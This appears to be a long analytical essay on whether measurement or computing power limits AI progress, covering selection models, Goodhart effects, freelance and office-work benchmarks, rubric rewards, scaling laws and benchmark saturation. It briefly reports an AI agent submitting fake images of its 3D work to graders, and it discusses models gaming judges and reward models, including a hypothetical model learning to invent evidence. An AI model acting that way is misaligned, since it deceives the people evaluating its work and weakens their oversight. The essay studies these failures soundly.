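A simple model puts measurement and computing power on the same scale. It is this reference's own illustration, built from standard statistics. A lab tries $n$ changes to its AI model. The true effects of these changes follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The lab tests every change and keeps the one with the best result. Its expected true gain is

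$$\text{gain} = r \times s \times E(n)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the test results and the true effects. $E(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

On average, the winning change scores $E(n)$ standard deviations above the mean on the test. Part of that lead is luck or error, so the change's expected true effect is only $r \times E(n)$ standard deviations above the mean true effect. One standard deviation of true effects is $s$, so the expected lead in true effect is $r \times E(n) \times s$.

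Suppose $s$ is 1 percentage point. With a perfect test and 10 changes, the lab gains 1.54 points on average. With $r = 0.5$, it gains only 0.77. To gain 1.54 points with the poorer test, it would have to try roughly 570 changes, which raises $E(n)$ to about 3.08.

| Correlation between test and true effect | Chance of picking the better of two random changes | Changes needed to match 10 under a perfect test |
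|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 15 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 67% | about 570 |
| 0.25 | 58% | more than a billion |

The number rises so steeply because the best of a large group is only slightly better than the best of a somewhat smaller one. Going from 10 changes to 1,000 takes a hundred times the work but only about doubles $E(n)$. Replacing a test with $r = 0.5$ by a perfect one also doubles the gain, with no extra experiments.

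When tests are already good, trying more changes can help more than improving the test. At $r = 0.9$, a lab that tries 10 changes would gain 11% from a perfect test and 21% from doubling the number of changes to 20. For that lab, the two options are about equal at $r = 0.82$. A lab that already tries 1,000 changes gains only 6% by doubling the number, so a perfect test would help it more unless $r$ is already above about 0.94. In this model, measurement matters most to labs with poor tests and to labs that already run many experiments.

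Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply an equivalent formula to a real selection process. They had small Qwen language models, made by Alibaba, repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, with four new versions in each round. To estimate the true effects, they scored every version on 600 questions that were not used in the selection.

When versions were selected using only 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average version was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. This fraction equals $r^2$ in the model, so $r$ was between about 0.1 and 0.7. A major lab would use far longer tests, so we can't infer much about its $r$ from these values. But they do show that measured scores can improve steadily even when a loop relies on evidence this weak. In a separate experiment that Hu and Tang preregistered, the final score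 on a reused 16-question test was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

### What computing power can repair

A test can have a low $r$ because its results are noisy or because it measures the wrong thing. If $c$ is the correlation between what the test measures and what the lab wants, and $\rho$ is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in its results that is not random, then

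$$r = c \times \sqrt{\rho}$$

Suppose a test measures exactly the right ability ($c = 1$) but has so few questions that $\rho = 0.25$. This gives $r = 0.5$. With ten times as many questions, $r$ rises to 0.88. A lab could use the same amount of testing to try 570 changes on the short test or 57 on the long one. With the long test, it would gain about $2.0s$ instead of $1.54s$ and have 513 fewer changes to develop.

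A test can be perfectly reliable ($\rho = 1$) and still measure the wrong ability. A lab might want code that other engineers can maintain, but test only whether the code runs correctly. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, then $r$ is 0.5, and extra questions won't raise it. The lab can try hundreds more changes to compensate, or find a way to measure maintainability. Wei's fourth condition, that verdicts follow real quality closely, covers both noise and testing the wrong ability, but computing power fixes only noise.

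In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 observes that many benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to collect and fast to check automatically. In shash42's view, such a benchmark really measures the simplest way to raise its score, which is often not the ability it is named after. Wei's conditions could make this worse, because a developer who looks for tasks that a program can check in seconds will find tests of whether code runs before tests of whether it is easy to maintain.

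Labs spend computing power on reducing noise in benchmark scores, which vary even between copies of a model saved late in the same training run. *Signal and Noise* found that the score of a model with a billion parameters (adjustable weights) varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 copies on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. Averaging scores over several copies made decisions more reliable. The paper also compared benchmarks by the ratio of the spread in scores between models to this kind of noise. That ratio explained about 63% of the variation in how often small experiments picked the right training data for larger models. Neither the spread nor the noise predicted much alone.

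More computing power can improve small experiments, even though it generally can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Labs use these experiments to choose training text for large models, but the text that suits a small model may not suit a large one. *DataDecide* (2025) examined this by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. It describes a trade-off between saving computation and choosing accurately among the collections. For the same computation, eight methods that extrapolate from several sizes gave no better decisions than ranking the collections at one size. A lab with more computing power can make the experiments more relevant by training models closer to the size it cares about.

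Testing AI agents also takes chips and money that could otherwise go to training. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one run of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 on a leading model before savings from caching. At that price, testing 10 changes once each would cost about $28,000, and testing 570 would cost about $1.6 million.

### Where the model is too simple

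The formula gives the gain over the average change, and the average change may do harm. After the first round in Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. If the average change lowers performance by $1s$, picking the best of 10 with $r = 0.5$ still lowers it by $0.23s$ on average. The lab can refuse any change that tests worse than the current version, but some harmful ones will pass by luck. Hu and Tang prove that when every proposal is equally harmful, performance drifts downwards while each accepted change appears to be an improvement.

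The model also assumes that the changes are independent, that each round uses new test questions, and that true effects and errors are both normally distributed. Hu and Tang found that true effects were lopsided, with an occasional disastrous rewrite. Their predictions of how much of the winner's advantage was real were off by an average of 0.06 when they assumed a normal distribution and 0.03 when they used the distribution they observed. The normal distribution was still a fair approximation for their purpose.

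A measurement can be a poor guide to true quality when selection is intense. If its errors are normally distributed, more intense selection always improves the expected true result, but by less and less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied reward models, which are trained to predict a preferred standard and then used in its place to grade other models. The grades kept rising as selection intensified, but true quality rose and then fell. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) confirms that a statistical model with normal errors can't produce such a fall.

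Extreme errors are one possible cause. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, the highest values of a measure can be negatively correlated with the goal. Selection can also lead to unfamiliar cases where the relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls extremal Goodhart. For example, a benchmark of persuasive writing might reward better arguments until a model learns to invent evidence. In either case, the figure of 570 changes is too optimistic, because trying that many with a poor test could leave the lab worse off than trying 10.

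Anyone who uses the formula also has to calculate $r$ for the right comparison. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) shows what can go wrong, using the tornado forecasts that John Finley made in 1884. They were 96.6% correct, but critics pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. A robot simulator can mislead in the same way. If it reflects only which tasks are easy and which are hard, its results can correlate well with real ones across all tasks and robots without showing which robot is better.

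Viola constructs two simulators whose results have the same correlation with reality, 0.954. When the lab uses them to choose among three robot control programs for each of three tasks, its choices fall 6.7 points of real success below the best ones with one simulator and 20 points below with the other. A correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing when there are fifteen or more programs to choose from. None of the 51 correlations that Viola collected from eleven robotics papers guarantees a choice within five points of the best on each task. These guarantees concern the worst case, whereas the selection model gives an average. But the model's formula needs the correlation among the changes that the lab is comparing, and published correlations usually don't measure that.

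Finally, the formula includes only one use of computing power, which is trying more changes. Labs also use computing power to train larger models and to let models reason for longer. The resulting improvements may need little selection, and the formula omits them. A low $r$ would show that a lab wastes much of its experimental effort, but not that all its progress depends on better tests.

### Does better measurement speed up AI?

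If poor tests slow AI progress, then people who build good ones speed it up, even if they build them to study AI's dangers. Wei calls good evaluations "the objective function for AI researchers", meaning the quantity they collectively try to maximise. In the selection model, raising $r$ makes every experiment more productive.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) illustrates the worry with METR, an organisation that assesses catastrophic risks from AI systems acting on their own. METR's best-known result is a graph of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The essay's author contributed a task to METR's test suite and is now less proud of that work.

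According to the essay, the effect comes mainly through money. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of agents on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on. They cited METR's finding that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend, they expected agents to complete tasks that take experts a day by 2028 and tasks that take experts a century by 2037. The graph could also become a target, which the essay compares to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who made the prediction, said in 2000 that it had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies invested enough to keep up with it.

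This is weak evidence that the graph caused additional investment. Sequoia's partners may have used it to explain a bet they would have made anyway, and anyone who used the models could see that they were improving. The essay raises the counter-argument that governments also use such evidence and might regulate AI better because of it. Its author still thinks the graph increases the risk overall, but is unsure.

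The worry that better measurement will accelerate AI progress applies more to some tests than to others. A developer who can run a test daily on each new version can use it to choose which changes to keep, so a cheap, fast and precise test of general ability would probably speed up progress the most. A secret test that an outside body ran once, just before a model's release, would help the developer much less with those choices. What a test measures matters too. The essay endorses METR's evaluations of monitorability, which measure how easily people can oversee what a model is doing. If developers improve what they can measure, a good test of monitorability gives them a way to make models easier to oversee, and without one they could improve general ability much faster than oversight.

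## Does AI progress follow what can be measured?

If measurement limits AI progress, AI should have improved fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check and slowest on tasks that only an experienced person can judge. Mathematics and programming fit that prediction, but paid freelance work fits it less well. Freelance work is hard to score automatically, yet the best AI agent completed 2.5% of one set of projects in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026.

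### Mathematics and code

Few things people write are as easy to check as a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI is also doing more than finding counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

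When solutions are easy to check, it is practical to try thousands of problems and keep the successes. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. They very roughly estimate that the computation for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was between $0.4 million and $4 million. A computer can check the Lean proofs, which matters because a 9% success rate would be of little use to mathematicians who had to read 4,000 long arguments to find the good ones. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

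Programs have a similar advantage because a computer can run them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which agents worked on automatically scored AI engineering tasks. In one, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline.

This pattern is weaker evidence for the measurement thesis than it looks, partly because progress is easiest to see where people can measure it. The open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* are an extreme case, since Epoch chose them so that a program could check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. Counting solved problems of this kind can't show progress on questions that no program can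 check. djbinder's ranking avoids this bias within mathematics, because it depends on what mathematicians write about, but it can't compare mathematics with other fields.

Developers have also put unusual effort into mathematics and code. Lambert wrote in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025) that labs pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks practically identical to popular benchmarks. In Lambert's view, researchers solve the domains they focus on and rarely solve one by accident. Code also has paying customers and a huge supply of public examples. Any of these factors could have produced fast progress in these fields, so a fairer test would compare checkable and uncheckable work within one field.

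### Research that no program can grade

AI research allows such a comparison because it combines engineering with decisions about what to investigate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped run.

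Kirgis and colleagues gave each of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from a different unpublished paper. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web, but it could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

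The agents' behaviour suggests that they lacked more than measurement or computing power. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. They also received dozens of rounds of criticism from AI reviewers, who raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. More feedback of the same kind would probably not have fixed these papers.

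Measurement could still be the deeper cause. A model might learn to abandon a failing project if developers could reward good research judgement in training, but such a reward is hard to build. The NeurIPS conference tested its reviewing by sending the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review process were rerun. Training on such decisions would give a model a very noisy signal about which research is good.

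Two papers are also a small sample, the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and developers have since released stronger models. The experiment is good evidence that a gap existed in mid-2026. It can't show that the gap is growing, since that would take repeated measurements of both kinds of work.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index provides repeated measurements of work that is hard to grade. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers, mostly to buy examples of their past work, and added some projects from other sources. The final 240 projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Each includes a client's brief, the input files and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the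 professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people independently compare it with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. A project passes if the majority say yes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They also judged that automated grading was not yet feasible.

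| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July results come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on an update by the Center for AI Safety. The November results come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Out of 240 projects, 2.5% is 6 and 41.3% is 99. The 95% confidence interval for the latest result is about 35% to 48%, so chance cannot explain the rise.

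The reliability of the judging needs rechecking now that agents succeed more often. In the original study, judges agreed 94.4% of the time. But two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. If each accepted a random 41.3%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so high agreement on the newest results would be much stronger evidence that the judging is reliable. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI work became more complex.

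The rise contradicts the strongest form of the measurement thesis, in which AI improves only where a program can check the answer. It doesn't rule out a weaker form, because parts of these projects are easy to check. In the 2025 tests, 17.6% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including an 8-second video for a client who wanted 8 minutes. A program could detect many of these faults. The most common problem was poor quality, at 45.6%, which a person usually has to judge. Mazeika and colleagues also traced many failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking requires looking at the result and interacting with it.

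Some of the later gains came from improving this kind of checking. According to 新智元, the harness in the July tests included a second AI agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief and sent the work back with a list of faults. This repeated until the agent accepted the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety credited this loop with turning extra spending into better work. Fable 5 had a limit of $150 per project, while the other models had $50, so the July results don't compare the models on equal terms.

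The same update tested AI judges as a replacement for people. Judges that the centre had calibrated on older models ranked the models roughly correctly, but overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself. An AI that judges poorly can still be a useful critic, because a critic helps whenever it finds a fault that the agent can fix, while a judge has to determine when no serious fault remains.

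Even this index leaves out some of the work that is hardest to measure. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to a client or working in a team, as well as search engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear. An agent that completed all 240 projects could still do poorly at the excluded work.

### GDPval and everyday office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on shorter and more clearly specified work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. A task might ask for a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without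 knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

In the first GDPval results, in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The best result on the Remote Labor Index in autumn 2025 was 2.5%. The kind of work probably explains this difference better than the difficulty of scoring, since both benchmarks relied on human judges. Most GDPval tasks call for text, tables or slides, while a freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may need a consistent set of 3D models or several minutes of animation.

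OpenAI also trained an automated grader for GDPval. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The AI judges used on freelance projects fell much further short of human performance, perhaps because a language model can read a legal brief more easily than it can inspect a building design.

Models that score highly on short tasks still fall short in ordinary jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none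 of six models reached the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A draft that meets two-thirds of the criteria may save a colleague time, but someone still has to find and fix its faults.

### Turning judgement into a reward

Human judges can score a finished model, but they are too slow to grade its attempts during reinforcement learning. The freelance evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, three judgements on each of 240 projects take about 137 hours, which is manageable for a test. Grading a million training attempts once each would take 190,000 hours, or about 95 years of full-time work by one person.

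Developers get round this by having one model write a rubric and another apply it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested the approach on medicine and science. For each question, a strong model looked at a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, labelled by importance. A smaller judge model then decided which criteria a new answer met. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies:

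$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a patient asks about chest pain. An essential criterion with weight 1.0 might require advice to seek urgent care, an important one with weight 0.7 might require a question about other symptoms, and an optional one with weight 0.3 might require plain language. An answer that meets the essential and optional criteria but not the important one scores $1.3/2.0 = 0.65$.

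Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with such rewards on about 20,000 questions in each subject. As a baseline, they trained the same model with a judge that gave each answer an overall mark. Their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than the baseline on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain could mean going from 0.30 to 0.39.

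The larger gain, on HealthBench, is less convincing because that benchmark also uses rubrics and a model judge. A model that learned to get high scores from rubric-based judges would do well on it even if its medical advice had improved less. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice answers, so its 7% gain is more independent evidence that the model learned something useful in training.

Rubrics therefore extend measurement to tasks without a single right answer, but they introduce new errors. In the freelance study, some work passed a rubric but failed a client's standard, and the AI judges became too generous when newer models produced the work. Training continually creates newer versions of a model, which can easily exploit flaws in a judge that scores in a fixed way.

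### How much progress comes from computing power?

Supporters of computing power as the main limit can point to scaling laws, which predict how a language model's error falls as it becomes larger and learns from more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

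$L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens of training text. $E$ is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. Ten times as much computing power removes about 30% of the avoidable error, $L - E$, if the developer divides it sensibly between model size and data. Abilities improve along the way without anyone having to write a test for each one.

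This success also depends on measurement, because each prediction can be checked against the actual next word in the text. The same experiments showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which used about the same training computation. Hoffmann and colleagues could not have found this improvement without both a precise measure and enough computing power to run hundreds of experiments.

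Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the contribution of computing power from that of better algorithms in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but they attributed more of the overall improvement to increased computing power.

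*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the algorithmic part, which earlier work had estimated as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over those years. Removing important innovations one at a time from small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the remainder came from the move to the Transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with scale. Including this effect, the paper accounts for a gain of about 6,930 times. A lab that had compared the Transformer with older networks only on small models would have seen a fraction of its eventual benefit.

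*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the leading models, differences in training computation explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Algorithms mattered more for smaller models, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

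These estimates make it unlikely that measurement has been the main limit on benchmark performance. They are less informative about the wider claim, because they measure progress by prediction error or benchmark scores. The analysis of 809 models would not detect a lack of progress on an ability that no benchmark covers. The historical estimates also mostly concern pretraining, so they leave out the newer gains from reinforcement learning.

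### What evaluation costs

Evaluation takes only a small share of spending at the largest labs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per run. Single runs can mislead because agents are inconsistent. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the example of τ-bench, a test of customer service, on which performance can drop from 60% in a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed in every one of eight runs. Repeating each of the leaderboard's runs eight times would raise its cost to about $320,000.

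By the same article's figures, training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million, so even the repeated comparison would add less than 1%. Running it on 100 candidate versions of one model would cost about $3.6 million, which is noticeable but affordable, provided the tests are informative enough to improve the choice among them.

The balance between training and evaluation is different when a test involves research. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine learning papers and grades the result against 8,316 criteria. Each full evaluation costs about $9,500. To evaluate a new kind of model across all of The Well, a collection of physics simulations, researchers must train it 80 times, for 12 hours each, which takes 80 times as much computing time as training it once.

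For traditional question-and-answer benchmarks, a carefully chosen subset of questions can rank models in nearly the same order at a hundredth of the cost or less. For agent benchmarks, known methods cut the cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and there is no general shortcut for tests that involve training. Evaluation is therefore becoming more expensive as it gets closer to real work, and universities and government institutes reach their budget limits long before the frontier labs do.

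### Evidence that would separate the two

Measurement and computing power compete for a lab's budget, but in training each usually makes the other more useful, because a model needs both many attempts and a grader that can recognise the good ones. The freelance results fit this pattern, since the critic helped agents make use of a larger budget.

A lab could test the relationship directly by training copies of one model on the same open-ended work. Some copies would get ten times as much computation, some a much better grader, and some both. Human experts who had no part in the training would judge the results. Suppose the experts accept 20% of the work from the basic version, 24% with only more computation, 30% with only a better grader and 50% with both. The separate gains are 4 and 10 points, but the combined gain is 30, so each input makes the other more valuable. If the two upgrades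 cost the same, measurement would also limit the basic version more than computation does.

Outsiders can look for natural experiments in fields that acquire their first reliable verifier. If measurement was holding back progress in such a field, progress should speed up sharply compared with similar fields that still lack a verifier. If computing power was the limit, both kinds of field should improve at similar rates as models grow. The comparison would have to account for the extra attention that a new verifier attracts. It would also need human-judged tests in both fields from before the verifier arrived, because otherwise the field with the verifier might appear to improve faster only because it was measured better.

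The organisers of the Remote Labor Index could run a smaller version of this test on its existing projects. They could ask people who haven't seen the AI results to rate how much of each project a program can check, then compare progress on the most and least checkable projects. Nearly equal gains would count against the measurement thesis. If the rise to 41.3% came mostly from projects with checkable parts, that would fit the thesis much better than the headline result alone does.

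## Why do benchmarks stop telling the best models apart?

Scores on the Remote Labor Index still have room to rise, but scores on many older benchmarks have almost none. Once a benchmark is saturated, developers can't use it to tell which changes to a model are worth keeping, and customers can't use it to choose between the best models.

### From GLUE to FrontierMath

GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine tests of how well a model understands English sentences. Models had overtaken its human baseline by 2019, when its designers released a harder collection called SuperGLUE. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE within 18 months (Esposito and Zhang, *The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026). MMLU followed in 2020 with exam questions in 57 subjects, and later benchmarks, such as GPQA, used questions that most graduates couldn't answer. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions by specialists in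 many fields. FrontierMath contains original mathematics problems that typically take a researcher several hours, and its hardest set is Tier 4.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 86.4% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (GPT-4, 2023) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (leading models, January 2025) | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1 with tools, 2026) |
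| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | under 2% (leading models, November 2024) | 87% (Claude Fable 5, 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro, 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |

The latest GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and Tier 4 scores come from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It lists six recent models with scores from 92.6% to 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions, so about seven questions separate the best model from the worst. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have more room to rise, and GPT-6 Astra is nearly 8 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on it. The rise since 2025 somewhat overstates the models' improvement, because the early models were tested without tools.

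FrontierMath went from almost no correct answers to saturation in under two years. AI models solved under 2% of its problems at launch (Digital Applied, 2026). GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% on Tiers 1–3, according to Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 cracked a 20-year math problem*. Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. In September 2026 it solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

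Some of this rise probably came from repairs to the test. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath problems and, to be cautious, assumed 10% in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In June 2026, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the old version and Claude Fable 5's 87% on the new one are not directly comparable.

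### Saturation and stagnation

Models can also tie on a benchmark that is far from solved. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but may be well below the test's ceiling.

LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to avoid contamination, is one of their examples of stagnation. Its top five models all scored around 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a more extreme case, a test of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. The test is far from solved, but it can't rank those four.

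The remedy depends on whether a benchmark is saturated or stagnated. Harder questions can help when it is saturated, but they would make *FrontierMath Erdős* even less informative about today's models. A stagnated benchmark may need more questions or a corrected answer key, or it may only need better models. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a new kind of model, such as one that reasons at length before answering, can spread the scores out again. Saturation can be hard to tell from stagnation because evaluators rarely know the true ceiling. If a fifth of the answers in a benchmark's key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 80%.

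A tie on one benchmark also doesn't mean the models are equally capable. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared published scores for 34 models released up to March 2026. The five best on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, were within 1.3 points of one another, but their GPQA Diamond scores were 9.1 points apart. Someone who used only the coding test would have missed a large difference in scientific reasoning. GPQA has since become less useful for telling the best models apart too.

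### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues set out to measure how common saturation is. They chose 60 text-only benchmarks for language models, mostly from reports by AI companies, and collected the top five scores on each from public leaderboards. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the random error expected in that gap. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores, as fractions, then

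$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$SE$ is the standard error of the difference and $R$ is the gap measured in standard errors. The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when $S$ is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above that. They found 29 benchmarks with an index of 0.7 or more, including 14 at 0.9 or more.

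In the usual formula, $m$ would be the number of questions, $n$. Akhtar and colleagues use $\sqrt{n}$ instead, which makes a large difference. Suppose the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, so

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.0736 + 0.09}{31.6}} \approx 0.072, \qquad R \approx 0.28, \qquad S \approx 0.93$$

This is very high saturation. With $m = 1{,}000$, the standard error falls to 0.0128, $R$ rises to 1.56 and $S$ drops to 0.09, so the same two scores would indicate low saturation.

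Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of $n$ because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With $n$ itself, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and almost always appear unsaturated. Another argument for a wider margin is that leaderboard scores contain errors that extra questions don't remove, such as those caused by differences in prompts and harnesses. But the square root only treats 1,000 questions as if they were about 32, and 10,000 as if they were 100, without estimating the size of those errors.

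The choice has little effect on which benchmarks look more saturated than others. The rank correlation between the two versions of the index is 0.92. But only 18.3% of the benchmarks, or 11 out of 60, stay in the same category. According to Akhtar and colleagues, most of the rest move to a neighbouring category. Some move further, as recalculating their five worked examples shows:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with $\sqrt{n}$ | Index with $n$ | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
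|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) | 0.6 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) | 1.4 |
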